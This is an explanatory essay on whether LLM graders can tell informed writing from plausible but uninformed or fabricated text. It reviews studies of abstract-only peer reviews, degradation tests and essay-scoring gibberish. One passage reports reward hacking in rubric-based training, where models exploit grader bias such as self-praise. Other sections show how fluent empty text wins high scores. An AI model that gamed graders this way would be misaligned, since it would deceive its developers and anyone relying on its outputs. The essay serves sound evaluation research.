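# Can AI graders tell informed writing from plausible writing that is uninformed or made up?

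## What an AI grader does and how it can be fooled by plausible text

An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model used to evaluate text. Researchers and companies use LLM graders when no program can check the text and human readers are too slow or too expensive. These graders evaluate summaries, answers to open questions, research reports and reviews of scientific papers. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE counted the words a text shared with a reference answer, which captured little of what makes a text good. An LLM can respond to meaning, but it can also respond to fluency, length and a confident tone, which a text can have even if its writer knew almost nothing about the subject.

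### How a grader works

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI grader as an LLM that takes an input, combined with a context, and generates an evaluation. The input is the text to grade, and the context is the rest of the prompt, usually instructions and criteria. One prompt in the survey contains instructions to rate summaries of a news article from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, followed by the article and the summary. The output can also be a yes or no, such as whether the article supports a given sentence, or a choice between two texts, sometimes with a tie allowed. The model generates the score by continuing the prompt with probable words, and nothing in this procedure forces it to check the summary line by line against the article.

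The prompt may include a source, a reference, both, or neither. The source is the material that the text is about, such as the paper under review or the article being summarized. A reference is another text on the same task, such as an answer key or a second reviewer's report, that the grader can compare with the text it is grading.

### Where people use LLM graders

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, uses a panel of judges to score a benchmark of 220 knowledge-work tasks, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The panel compares two models' work at a time, and the wins and losses are used to calculate each model's Elo rating, as in chess. Another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, described in the company's *All evaluations*, includes a check of which of two submissions is more thorough, rigorous and well supported. A submission with invented support can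 win that comparison if the judge considers only how well supported it looks, and the ranking then misleads anyone who uses it to choose a model.

Training a model on a grader's scores can amplify the grader's errors. A developer has a model write several answers to a question, has a grader score them against a rubric (a list of criteria for that question), and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard method for tasks without verifiable answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the grader's score as a sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can increase the bias as easily as the quality. To observe this, they added a bonus for answers that contain self-praise and trained a small model on health questions.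 The model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. The same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. A grader that scores empty but plausible text too highly would presumably teach a model to write more of it.

Scientific conferences now use LLMs to review papers and to check reviews. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added one LLM-written review to each of 22,977 submissions for its 2026 meeting (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Those reviews gave no scores, and AAAI is again excluding ratings in 2027 and leaving the decisions to humans. Other conferences receive LLM ratings unofficially. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A detector had labelled 21% of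 them as AI-generated.

ICLR holds reviewers responsible for whatever their LLM writes and forbids them to fabricate. Someone still has to find the fabrications, and with so many reviews to check, that may well be another LLM. ICLR had already tested an LLM that gave reviewers feedback, in a 2025 study of more than 20,000 reviews. If a checker like this passes an empty review, the decision on a paper can depend on the opinion of someone who never read it.

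### Uninformed, fabricated and badly written text

Uninformed text reads as if its writer had studied the material it discusses, but the writer had little or no access to that material. A reviewer who has seen only a paper's abstract might write, "The approach is promising, but the evaluation should cover more datasets, and the authors should discuss how sensitive the method is to its settings." These comments may all be true, but they would apply about as well to another paper.

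Fabricated content means results, facts, experiences or sources that the writer invented. For example, a review might object to a drop in accuracy "in Table 4" of a paper that has no Table 4. Uninformed writers are tempted to fabricate, so uninformed writing often contains fabricated content, but either can occur without the other. For example, the abstract-only review above is uninformed but invents nothing, and a reviewer who has read the whole paper can still make up a citation.

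Badly written text can still be informed. The review "Thm 2 wrong. Proof need f bounded, in sec 5 is not" is clumsy and rather rude, but if it is correct, it is more useful to an editor than either of the other two. A grader that rewards polish will rank the three reviews in the wrong order.

Whether a text is uninformed depends on how it was produced, which its style doesn't reliably show. Baumann and colleagues had LLM reviewers assess 60 papers and found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of them. The most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. Yet the LLM reviewers had the full text of each paper, so stock phrases can come from a writer who had all the relevant material. A grader that marks down these phrases is penalising style, and it may miss an uninformed review that avoids them.

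Empty text fooled automatic graders before LLMs were used for grading. In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of complete gibberish ("student is both inquisitive and tranquil"). *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that e-rater, the scoring engine made by Educational Testing Service (ETS), gave 16 of 38 BABEL essays the top mark of 6 on the practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The engine added up measurable proxies for good writing, such as rare words, long words and length. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor responded for ETS in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). They ran 106,239 BABEL essays through e-rater, confirmed that most earned a 4 or 5, and trained a detector that made no errors on 41,260 test essays, real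 and fake. Among 434,656 real exam essays, the detector flagged 90 by the paper's task-by-task count (the abstract gives 76), and human raters had marked all but one of those as 1 or unscorable. In high-stakes tests, a flagged essay goes to a human. Perelman replied that although no candidate could run the generator in an exam room, any candidate can memorise long words and pad an essay, and that the updated e-rater still gave the gibberish moderate to high marks. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) found that almost all the scoring models it tested also gave BABEL essays at least 60% of the score range. The ETS detector worked because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that its statistics hardly overlap with those of students' writing. A plausible review that an LLM writes from an abstract doesn't have such strange vocabulary.

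### Three points at which a grader can fail

Suppose a grader gives 8 out of 10 to a review whose writer never opened the paper. The error could have arisen at any of three points, and each needs a different fix.

An AI grader may lack the information it needs to check a text. For example, a peer review might criticize Table 4 of a paper that has no Table 4. If the prompt contains the review and a list of criteria but not the paper, the grader can't tell from the prompt that the table doesn't exist. It can judge only whether the criticism sounds like something a reviewer would write, and a competent fabrication will sound that way. A more capable model would help only to the extent that it already knew the paper. The solution is to give the grader the paper, or at least a reference review by someone who has read it.

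A grader can also fail by not checking the material it has. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The grader had everything it needed, a criterion and an answer that either met it or did not. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and had three stronger models judge the same answers. In medicine, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% throughout.

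Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 of these unearned credits by cause. In 21.1% the grader had accepted an answer for being on the right topic, and in 17.9% it had inferred a claim that the answer never made. Both errors favour uninformed text, which is written to be on topic but leaves the reader to fill in the substance. GPT-4o-mini is an old and cheap model, so the 65% is a poor guide to current graders. The mix of errors may be a better guide, since it was nearly identical for the two graders even though the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

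Finally, the grader may find the fault but barely lower the score. It may comment that the review "stays rather general" and still give it a 7. This can happen when a rubric averages several criteria. Suppose the criteria are clarity, tone, structure and substance, and a review earns 8 on each. An empty review that matches it on the first three but earns 4 on substance still averages 7. The AAAI trial hints at the same weakness. Survey respondents rated the LLM reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors, but also found them more prone to overemphasise minor issues. Finding a fault and judging how much it matters seem to be separate abilities. Giving the grader more source material will not fix this problem, but changing the scoring rule might.

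Telling which of these happened requires the grader's written comments or a comparison of its scores with and without the source, because the score alone does not show it.

### Degradation tests, manipulation tests and two statistics

Nobody can say exactly what score a given review deserves, so it is much easier to test a grader with a degradation test, which removes information from a text and checks that the score falls. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest current account of such tests. The experimenter might delete every other sentence, and might then have an LLM fill the gaps using only what is left, so that the text keeps roughly its old length. A harsher version replaces the text with a surface report, which an LLM writes from weak context only (the abstract of a paper, or the headline and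 first paragraph of a news story).

A manipulation test changes a text without adding information and checks whether the score rises. For instance, Xu and colleagues have an LLM rephrase the text, or append the same meaningless sentences to every text. A grader passes their test if the scores show no statistically significant increase. This standard is lenient when the sample is small, because a real increase can go undetected.

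A grader can pass either test alone for bad reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a grader that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is also unaffected by irrelevant influences. They made small edits to scientific claims and tested seven LLM graders on them. Some edits changed only the wording. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, by widening the population it covered or deleting a hedge. At settings where the graders kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it for only 31.9% of the harmful ones. An edit of a word or two is harder to catch than the removal of half a review's content, so this result doesn't show how often graders miss harmful changes in general.

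Chen and colleagues also write that earlier work had tested only for steadiness, but this claim overstates the gap. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) summarises a 2024 benchmark, FBI, in which LLM graders often missed the drop in quality when a text's facts, reasoning or coherence had been deliberately damaged.

Graders use different scales, so experimenters report the result of either test as a standardised mean difference, d. This is the change in the average score divided by the spread (the standard deviation, or SD) of the scores:

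d = (mean after − mean before) / √((SD before² + SD after²) / 2)

If a set of reviews averages 6.0 before a degradation and 6.7 after it, with a spread of 1.0 both times, then d = 0.7 / 1.0 = +0.7. The grader scored the reviews higher after they lost information, whereas a sound grader would have produced a negative d. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, measured a similar d of +0.715 for a GPT-4o grader when they replaced human reviews with ones that an LLM had written from the abstract alone.

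The size of d needs careful interpretation because it depends on the spread of the scores as well as the size of the drop. If a grader takes a tenth of a point off every degraded review, a significance test on the paired scores will almost certainly detect the drop, but with a spread of 1.0 the d is only −0.1. In that case, the grader has detected the fault but barely penalised it. Conversely, if a grader gives almost everything an 8, its scores have so little spread that a trivial shift can produce a large d.

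AUC, the other common statistic, is the chance that a score ranks a random good case above a random bad one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the score tends to rank cases backwards. Baumann and colleagues used it to measure how well review scores separated accepted from rejected papers at ICLR 2026. Across 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, the AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score. In 100 random pairs of an accepted and a rejected paper, the human scores would therefore rank the accepted one higher about 82 times, and the AI scores about 71 times. Some of that gap may have little to do with judgement, because most reviews at the conference were human, so a paper's human average probably rested on more reviews and was less noisy.

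If the scores in the worked example follow a bell curve, a d of +0.7 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.31. Given one intact review and one degraded review at random, the grader would score the intact one higher about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

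## Reviews written from the abstract alone

Peer review suits a test of uninformed writing because every paper comes with an abstract. An experimenter can give a writer only the abstract and know exactly what the writer never saw. Xu and colleagues ran this test in 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025, reporting the d of +0.715 mentioned earlier. That number is out of date, because newer models have long since overtaken their grader, GPT-4o. Three of the four researchers have since run a wider version of the test on newer graders (Xu and colleagues, 2026). The original design still deserves a close look because it is easy to conclude more from the result than it supports.

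### The experiment

Xu and colleagues drew 300 papers at random from ICLR 2023, with three human reviews of each. One review was the candidate, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10, with 5 as the average. The other two served as references for other metrics, and GPT-4o never saw them. The researchers then altered or replaced the candidate, had GPT-4o score the new version, and compared the average scores before and after the change.

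The researchers removed information from human reviews in three ways. First, they deleted every other sentence but kept the section headings. Second, they made the same cuts but had GPT-4o fill each gap with a sentence in the reviewer's style, and told it to add nothing significant. Third, they replaced the human review with one by Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, which had received only the paper's abstract. They also tried rephrasing by GPT-4o, rephrasing by Meta's Llama 3.1, and padding, none of which should raise a score.

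| Change to the human review | d of the GPT-4o grader's scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.290 | −1.343 to −1.238 |
| Gaps refilled with filler | −0.417 | −0.472 to −0.363 |
| Replaced by a review written from the abstract | +0.715 | +0.630 to +0.799 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.187 | +0.153 to +0.221 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.104 | +0.060 to +0.147 |
| Padded | +0.105 | +0.069 to +0.140 |

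If the scores follow a bell curve, a random intact review would outscore a random half-deleted one about 82 times in 100 and a random refilled one about 62 times, but a random abstract-only one only about 31 times.

Xu and colleagues told Claude that it had only the abstract, then asked for at least four reasons to accept the paper and four to reject it, each with sub-bullets giving detailed arguments and "evidence from the paper". They also asked for a section on the clarity and reproducibility of the full text, which Claude had not seen. An honest reviewer would have left much of this blank. A writer who fills it in has to extrapolate from the abstract, write comments that fit almost any paper, or make things up. The abstract-only reviews therefore probably contained some fabricated content, and they were certainly written to look informed. They seem a fair model of what a reviewer would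 submit after pasting an abstract into a chatbot just before a deadline, but a less fair model of the work of a careful writer who knows little, whose review might be short and full of caveats.

### Why the grader caught the deletions and missed the abstract-only reviews

The study's appendix shows that GPT-4o's prompt contained the full text of the paper, followed by the review, so its poor grading can't be explained by a lack of access to the papers. However, when Xu and colleagues prepared papers for another part of the study, they used a converter that kept the captions of figures and tables but dropped their contents, and they removed the references and appendices. If GPT-4o received the same files, it could not have checked a number in a table, but it could still have seen whether the paper described an experiment that the review called missing.

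The rubric offers a better explanation. GPT-4o had to weigh four criteria:

- **Understanding:** whether the reviewer grasped the paper's contributions, methods and results.
- **Coverage:** whether the review dealt with all the major parts, from the problem to the conclusions.
- **Substantiation:** whether the comments cited specific examples from the paper.
- **Constructiveness:** whether the suggestions would help the authors.

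A reviewer can go a long way towards meeting all four criteria from the abstract alone. An abstract states the contribution, the method and the main result, so restating it demonstrates a kind of understanding. It often touches on every major part of the paper, so the reviewer can mention them all. A phrase from the abstract will pass a grader's check for specific references to the paper. Suggestions such as "test on more datasets" need no knowledge of the paper. The criteria did not cover whether the criticisms were true.

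Deleting half the sentences, by contrast, leaves damage that a grader can notice without consulting the paper, such as an objection without its reason or a question without the remark that explained it. When the gaps were refilled, the drop shrank to about a third of its size. The refilled reviews looked whole again, but every other sentence was deliberately bland, which a grader can also notice from the review alone, though less easily.

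A review written from the abstract alone has no obvious flaws when read without the paper. For example, a comment that the paper never measures how its method behaves on larger inputs is good if that's true and worthless if the paper devotes a section to it. To catch such errors, GPT-4o would have had to check each comment against the paper, but the prompt asked for an analysis of each criterion instead. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of scores, which can't show whether GPT-4o skipped the check or made it and disregarded the result.

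Other evidence from the same year suggests that models would have done the check badly even if asked. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, had 40 researchers in natural language processing mark each deficient sentence in 380 human reviews of 100 papers, for instance one that misread the paper or criticised it without support. Six models were then asked to find the same sentences. Claude Opus got the best result, which combined two prompts. It found on average 42% of the marked sentences, and only 17% of the sentences it flagged were ones the experts had marked. Superficial comments, which are likely to be common in a review written from the abstract alone, were among the kinds of fault that the stronger models missed most often.

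### How much of the gain could be style

The comparison has a serious flaw because it changes two things at once. When Xu and colleagues replaced a human review with Claude's, they removed the information drawn from the body of the paper, but they also changed the writer from a person to a language model. GPT-4o might give higher scores to the way language models write. In that case, +0.715 would measure the effect of writing style and reveal little about how GPT-4o treats missing information.

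The manipulations show roughly how large this effect is. Rephrasing kept the human reviewer's points but changed the wording, with instructions to improve fluency and grammar. It raised the score by 0.187 with GPT-4o as the writer and by 0.104 with Llama 3.1. Padding added stock opening sentences to each section, including a one-line GPT-4o summary of the review's own main strengths and weaknesses, and raised the score by 0.105. The larger rephrasing gain and the padding gain add up to about 0.29, or roughly 40% of the abstract-only gain. This sum is crude because the effects may overlap and each d is relative to its own spread of scores.

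Xu and colleagues repeated the rephrasing on 300 Yelp restaurant reviews and found larger gains, +0.300 and +0.453, perhaps because diners' prose leaves more room for improvement. Even the larger of these is well below 0.715, so better style alone probably doesn't explain the result.

But a model-written review may also give more reasons than a human one. Claude had to produce at least eight, each with sub-bullets, while a human reviewer who finds two fatal problems may describe them and stop. Rephrasing a human review adds no reasons, so it doesn't measure how much higher GPT-4o would score a longer list. The steep fall after deletion suggests that it would score one much higher. The remaining 60% or so of the gain could therefore come from apparent thoroughness, which is neither style in the narrow sense nor knowledge of the paper.

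A test could separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the information by having Claude review each paper twice under the same instructions, once from the abstract and once from the full text, and having the same grader score both reviews. Xu and colleagues had nearly everything they needed for this. In another part of the study, 20 models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, reviewed the same set of ICLR papers from the full text, under nearly the same instructions as for the abstract-only reviews. The researchers scored these full-text reviews with their own metric but not with the GPT-4o grader.

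The experiment does not establish whether GPT-4o penalised Claude's abstract-only reviews for missing information, because the published numbers don't show how Claude's reviews would have scored had it read the full papers. The abstract-only reviews scored about 0.7 spreads above the human ones. If full-paper reviews would have scored 1.5 above, GPT-4o did penalise the missing information, by about 0.8, but a strong preference for model-written reviews hid the penalty. If they would have scored 0.7 above, there was no penalty. In either case, GPT-4o on average ranked a reviewer who had never seen the paper above one who had at least been able to read it. That was a bad ranking, which matters more to an editor than whether there was a penalty.

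### The case for the grader

Claude's reviews were probably not better than the human ones, so carelessness by human reviewers is unlikely to justify the ranking. In sentence-level marks collected by Du and colleagues, experts found fault with 6.3% of the sentences in human reviews and 14.0% of those in reviews by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus. These models did worse than people even though they reviewed whole papers and were stronger than the model that worked from the abstract. Still, 72% of the human reviews contained at least one deficient sentence, so the standard that Claude had to beat was not very high.

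A better defence is that the same grader did well on a more ordinary task. Xu and colleagues used about 180 reviews that students in a graduate machine-learning class had written of one another's 30 project proposals. An instructor had graded the reviews A, B or C. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.537 with the instructor's grades, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This was the highest of the ten metrics compared. The best version of the researchers' own metric, which scores the information a review shares with other reviews of the same work, reached 0.479. With so few reviews, that gap could be due to chance, but both metrics did far better than the older ones, several of which correlated negatively with the grades. GPT-4o was also the most sensitive of the ten to both kinds of sentence deletion.

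I see no conflict between this success and the failure on abstract-only reviews, as they test different things.

The students had all received the proposals they were reviewing. Those who took more trouble presumably wrote longer and more specific reviews, so a grader that rewards the look of thoroughness would agree with the instructor most of the time. A review looks thorough without being thorough only when its writer can produce that look with little effort, which is rare in a class of students writing by hand. A high correlation with human marks is therefore weak evidence of how a grader will treat uninformed text from a language model.

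### Whether models write a different review when they have the whole paper

The result of the missing comparison would also depend on the writer. If Claude would have written much the same review from the full paper as from the abstract, no grader could fairly give the two very different scores.

The most direct evidence comes from *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026), which used 58 journal articles by staff of the University of Sheffield's Information School, along with the department's confidential ratings and reports. In March 2025, GPT-4o assessed each article 30 times from the title and abstract and 30 times from the full text, using the criteria of Britain's national research assessment. The researchers converted each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar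 the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. Abstract-only reports were almost as similar to full-text reports of the same article (0.89 to 0.97, depending on the article) as repeated full-text reports were to each other (0.92 to 0.97).

These similarities probably overstate how alike the reports are. The reports all followed the same criteria and repeated the same official phrases, such as "world-leading", which makes any two of them look alike. An embedding can also miss the difference between a true comment and a false one. Two of the researchers closely read the reports on 15 of the articles and found abstract-only reports with complaints about missing details that the article contained. One included a request for more on the sample size, the participants and the coding of the data, all of which the full text described. Access to the article therefore affected whether some comments were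 correct, even though it barely changed the similarity score. A grader with the article could catch these errors. The department's own reports were more specific than GPT-4o's and showed more knowledge of the field.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, varied the amount of text in smaller steps. They asked GPT-4o whether a paper on anonymous decentralised computing had a strong research background and addressed an important question. Its answers had essentially the same content whether they gave it the title and abstract, the title, abstract and introduction, or the whole paper. When they gave it only the title, it confidently described a different paper from the same batch, one about recognising names in Chinese text.

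This is a vivid illustration but weak evidence. The published comparison shows only one question about one paper, and abstracts normally answer that kind of question. The system also retrieved passages from a database of five papers, so GPT-4o may not have read the whole text even when it was available. When the model invented an answer, it had been instructed in the reviewing prompt not to reply that it didn't know.

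In an earlier study, from 2024, Du and colleagues examined 60 reviews that the three models named above had written of 20 papers. In the sections on strengths, 53.2% of the sentences rephrased the submission, and most of the others could be inferred from the abstract and introduction, where authors advertise their work. Human reviewers had disputed 34.5% of these strengths for accepted papers and 51.9% for rejected ones. The weaknesses were mostly generic, such as requests for more experiments or more languages, which would suit almost any paper in the field. The models praised the writing of every paper, including the 15% that both the human reviewers and the meta-reviewer had found hard to follow. On average, the models rated accepted papers 7.43 and rejected ones 7.47, while people rated them 6.41 and 4.81.

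Studies of review scores, rather than wording, mostly find that the full text adds little accuracy. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had five open-weight models rate the ideas in 26,391 papers from their abstracts. The best correlation with human review scores was about 0.15. Nine models then reviewed full texts without a proportionate improvement, and their average ratings ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10. However, the models rated only the idea in the first task and the whole paper in the second. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (2024) reports that, for physics papers, the full text made no difference to ChatGPT's agreement with reviewers on originality and significance. It increased agreement on clarity but reduced it on validity, the quality one would most expect to need the full text.

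Some evidence suggests that the full text does make a difference. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a model compared papers with one another instead of rating each one separately. Across 100 papers, its agreement with human judgements reached about 0.70 with full texts and 0.66 with abstracts, and the gap was as wide as 0.10 at other settings. The full text can also change a score without making it more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) finds that full texts generally raise the scores of health and life science articles and alter which topics do well. The full text may also lead to a more useful review even when the score stays the same. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites work in which full texts supported more detailed feedback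 but did not help with scoring.

The 2024 experiment contains a hint that having the full paper made a difference. On Xu and colleagues' alternative score, the abstract-only reviews were less informative than the human ones, while several large models that had the full paper scored higher than the human reviewers. Xu and colleagues suspected that these models were retrieving strengths and limitations already stated in the papers. Once they discounted such statements, the human reviewers ranked first. This fits the finding of Du and colleagues. The models did take more from the full paper, but much of it was the authors' own account of their work.

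Newer models still write fairly similar reviews of different papers. Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so that formulaic summaries would not inflate the similarity. GPT-5.1's reviews were 33% to 36% more similar to one another than human reviews were, and Claude's were 23% to 26% more similar. But similar reviews can still be informed. Respondents to the AAAI survey favoured LLM reviews for finding technical errors, which a reviewer can rarely do from an abstract. Having only the abstract probably worsens a current model's reviews more than it worsened Claude 3 Sonnet's. That should make its abstract-only reviews easier to tell from its full-paper ones, provided that the grader checks them against the paper.

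## Thin answers put to newer graders

The finding that GPT-4o preferred reviews written from the abstract alone comes from one grader and one conference. In August 2026 Xu and colleagues published a wider version of the test that also covered summaries and answers to questions. Their graders were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, and the older GPT-4o-mini. On conference reviews, the three newer graders had a much weaker preference for the uninformed version than GPT-4o did, but they still did not mark it down. On medical questions they preferred the uninformed answer by a wide margin, possibly correctly.

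### How the researchers made the surface reports

The test covered six datasets. One contains peer reviews of ICLR 2026 papers, and another contains the students' peer reviews of 30 project proposals from the 2024 study. SummEval contains summaries of news articles, and SPACE contains summaries of guests' opinions of hotels. LFQA-E contains answers to questions from a Reddit forum and Chinese exams, and MedAESQA contains answers to health questions from the public.

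Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the surface reports from a paper's abstract, a news article's headline and first paragraph, or only the question. For the student proposals, Xu and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to write short abstracts in 2024, and these were presumably reused.

Each grader then scored the original text and the surface report against a reference. The reference was another reviewer's report on the same work for peer reviews, and a model summary or answer for the other tasks. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4o had the paper itself. A grader with only a reference can detect that a review leaves out a point the other reviewer made, but it can't check whether an objection is true.

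### Results by dataset

The table gives d for the three newer graders, which is negative where the surface reports scored lower than the originals.

| Texts | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of hotel reviews (SPACE) | −1.81 | −2.51 | −1.28 |
| Reviews of student proposals | −1.57 | −1.65 | −1.52 |
| Reviews of ICLR 2026 papers | +0.18 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.47 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
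| Forum and exam answers (LFQA-E) | +0.81 | +0.69 | +0.51 |
| Answers to health questions (MedAESQA) | +1.21 | +1.18 | +1.01 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.14 to 0.22 on either side of each value, so the values for Sonnet and GPT-5-mini on ICLR reviews and for GPT-5-mini on news summaries are indistinguishable from zero. The interval for Haiku's +0.18 on ICLR reviews only just excludes zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, Sonnet would score a random surface answer above a random original about 80% of the time for health questions and about 12% of the time for student proposals.

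GPT-4o-mini marked down the surface reports of hotels and student proposals, but not those in the other four datasets. It also failed a more basic test. When the researchers replaced a review with a real review of a different paper or project, its scores did not fall significantly for the ICLR papers or the student proposals. Few people would choose it as a grader today, so the rest of this section is mostly about the other three graders.

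The hotel result is the easiest to explain, because nobody can guess what guests thought of a particular hotel's breakfast. A summary that omits this or gets it wrong will not match the reference.

### Why student proposals and ICLR papers came out so differently

The same model wrote the surface reports for both sets of peer reviews, and the same graders scored them, yet the results differ by more than one and a half spreads. The wrong-paper test may explain the difference. For student proposals, a review of the wrong project lowered the scores by 1.45 for Haiku, 1.67 for Sonnet and 1.23 for GPT-5-mini, about as much as a surface report did. The graders treated the surface reports much like reviews of the wrong project. For ICLR papers, a review of the wrong paper lowered the scores by 1.25, 3.99 and 3.47, while a surface report did not lower them.

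So the surface reports of student proposals were probably easy to catch. A short abstract of a student's plan may contain so little that a review based on it hardly connects with what other students wrote. The format may also have mattered, because the students answered set prompts about likely roadblocks and ideas for improvement. An ICLR abstract, by contrast, contains enough for a reviewer to stay on topic for a whole page. The ICLR test is therefore much closer to the case that worries editors, and success on student proposals offers little reassurance about that case.

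A d near zero could still hide a small penalty. Having a model rephrase an ICLR review raised Sonnet's scores by 0.25 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.17. If the surface reports got the same lift from their style, Sonnet deducted about 0.20 for the missing information and GPT-5-mini about 0.14. These estimates are crude, but they are far smaller than the drops of 1.40 and 1.11 when every other sentence of a review was deleted. The newer graders share GPT-4o's weakness of penalising visible gaps far more than ignorance of the paper.

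Better graders may explain some of the change from +0.715 to roughly zero, but nearly everything else in the experiment changed as well, including the writer of the surface reports and the material in the grader's prompt. The human reviews used for comparison also changed. Reviewers for ICLR 2023 wrote before the release of ChatGPT, while Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, found some AI involvement in over half of the ICLR 2026 reviews. A model-written surface report gains little from its polish if the original is equally polished. Some of the originals and references may also be uninformed, which would make the surface reports look better than they should.

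### Whether the surface reports were really worse

Xu and colleagues count a grader as failing whenever it does not mark down a surface report. That is fair only if the surface report is worse than the text it replaced. The study has human ratings of the original texts but not of the surface reports, so the best available evidence on whether the reports are worse is where the originals came from.

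The original answers in the medical dataset were not very good. *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) uses 40 popular questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, such as "When should I treat high blood pressure?" Teams in a 2024 research competition built systems that searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and had a language model write an answer from the abstracts they found. The models ranged from Mistral-7B, which was small even then, to GPT-4o. Clinicians judged 1,108 of the 1,200 answers acceptable, but acceptable answers could still contain a lot of clutter. One, on physical therapy for a slipped disc, included praise for the "mathematical expression ability of the logistic regression model". The system had evidently copied this from an abstract, so having a source made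 the answer worse.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a stronger model than most of those, and it has presumably seen many explanations of high blood pressure in training, so it can write a sound answer from the question alone. For a patient's purposes, that answer is informed, and Sonnet's +1.18 may largely be a correct judgement that the newer model writes better answers.

The surface answers were surely worse in one respect, their sourcing. Gupta and colleagues built the dataset to test whether a published abstract supports each statement in an answer. A model that answers from memory has looked nothing up, so any citation it gives is either recalled or made up. A doctor who wants to check the answer might reasonably prefer the clumsier original. A grader that compares the content of two answers is unlikely to take this into account.

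For the forum and exam questions, the objection is even stronger, because there was no source to take away. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) collected answers by people on the forum and by students in exams, then added answers by Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which, like Haiku, had received only the question. They deliberately avoided stronger models because their annotators would have struggled to tell such good answers apart. Replacing a GPT-3.5 answer with a Haiku 4.5 answer therefore brings in a better writer with the same information, so Sonnet's +0.69 can't be counted against it.

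The news summaries are harder to judge. Journalists put the main facts first, so a writer who has only the headline and the opening has much of what a summary needs. In *SummEval* (2020), three experts rated summaries of 100 articles written by systems from 2017 to 2019, along with a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. The baseline scored 4.14 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.77 for the reference summaries that came with the articles, and only the newest systems beat it. The weakest system scored 3.15 for relevance and 3.27 for factual consistency. A modern model's rewrite of the opening might well deserve a higher score than originals like these. It would still miss anything important that appears later in the article, and the first paragraph of a news story is often shorter than the three sentences the baseline copied.

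For news, the graders compared summaries with references that the experts thought were worse than the copied openings. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference summary alone did not help a judge find errors in news summaries. The judge's balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 with neither reference nor article. The small positive values for news may therefore reflect a sensible preference, a grader that can't detect what is missing, or both.

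The objection is much weaker for peer review. A model can use general knowledge to explain how to treat high blood pressure, but not to work out what is in section 5 of a new paper. It might still reach roughly the right verdict fairly often from the abstract alone. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's ratings of papers from their abstracts had a correlation of 0.42 with human scores. But a review also has to give reasons, and asking for an experiment that the paper already contains is a bad reason even when the verdict is right.

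One of the study's information-based scores supports the same conclusion. It measures how many of the reference's claims a text supports, and it fell significantly for surface reports of ICLR papers, student proposals and hotels, but not for news summaries or either set of answers. This is what one would expect if the surface reports lost information in the first three cases but little in the others. The score is only partly independent evidence, because Haiku made the judgements it is based on.

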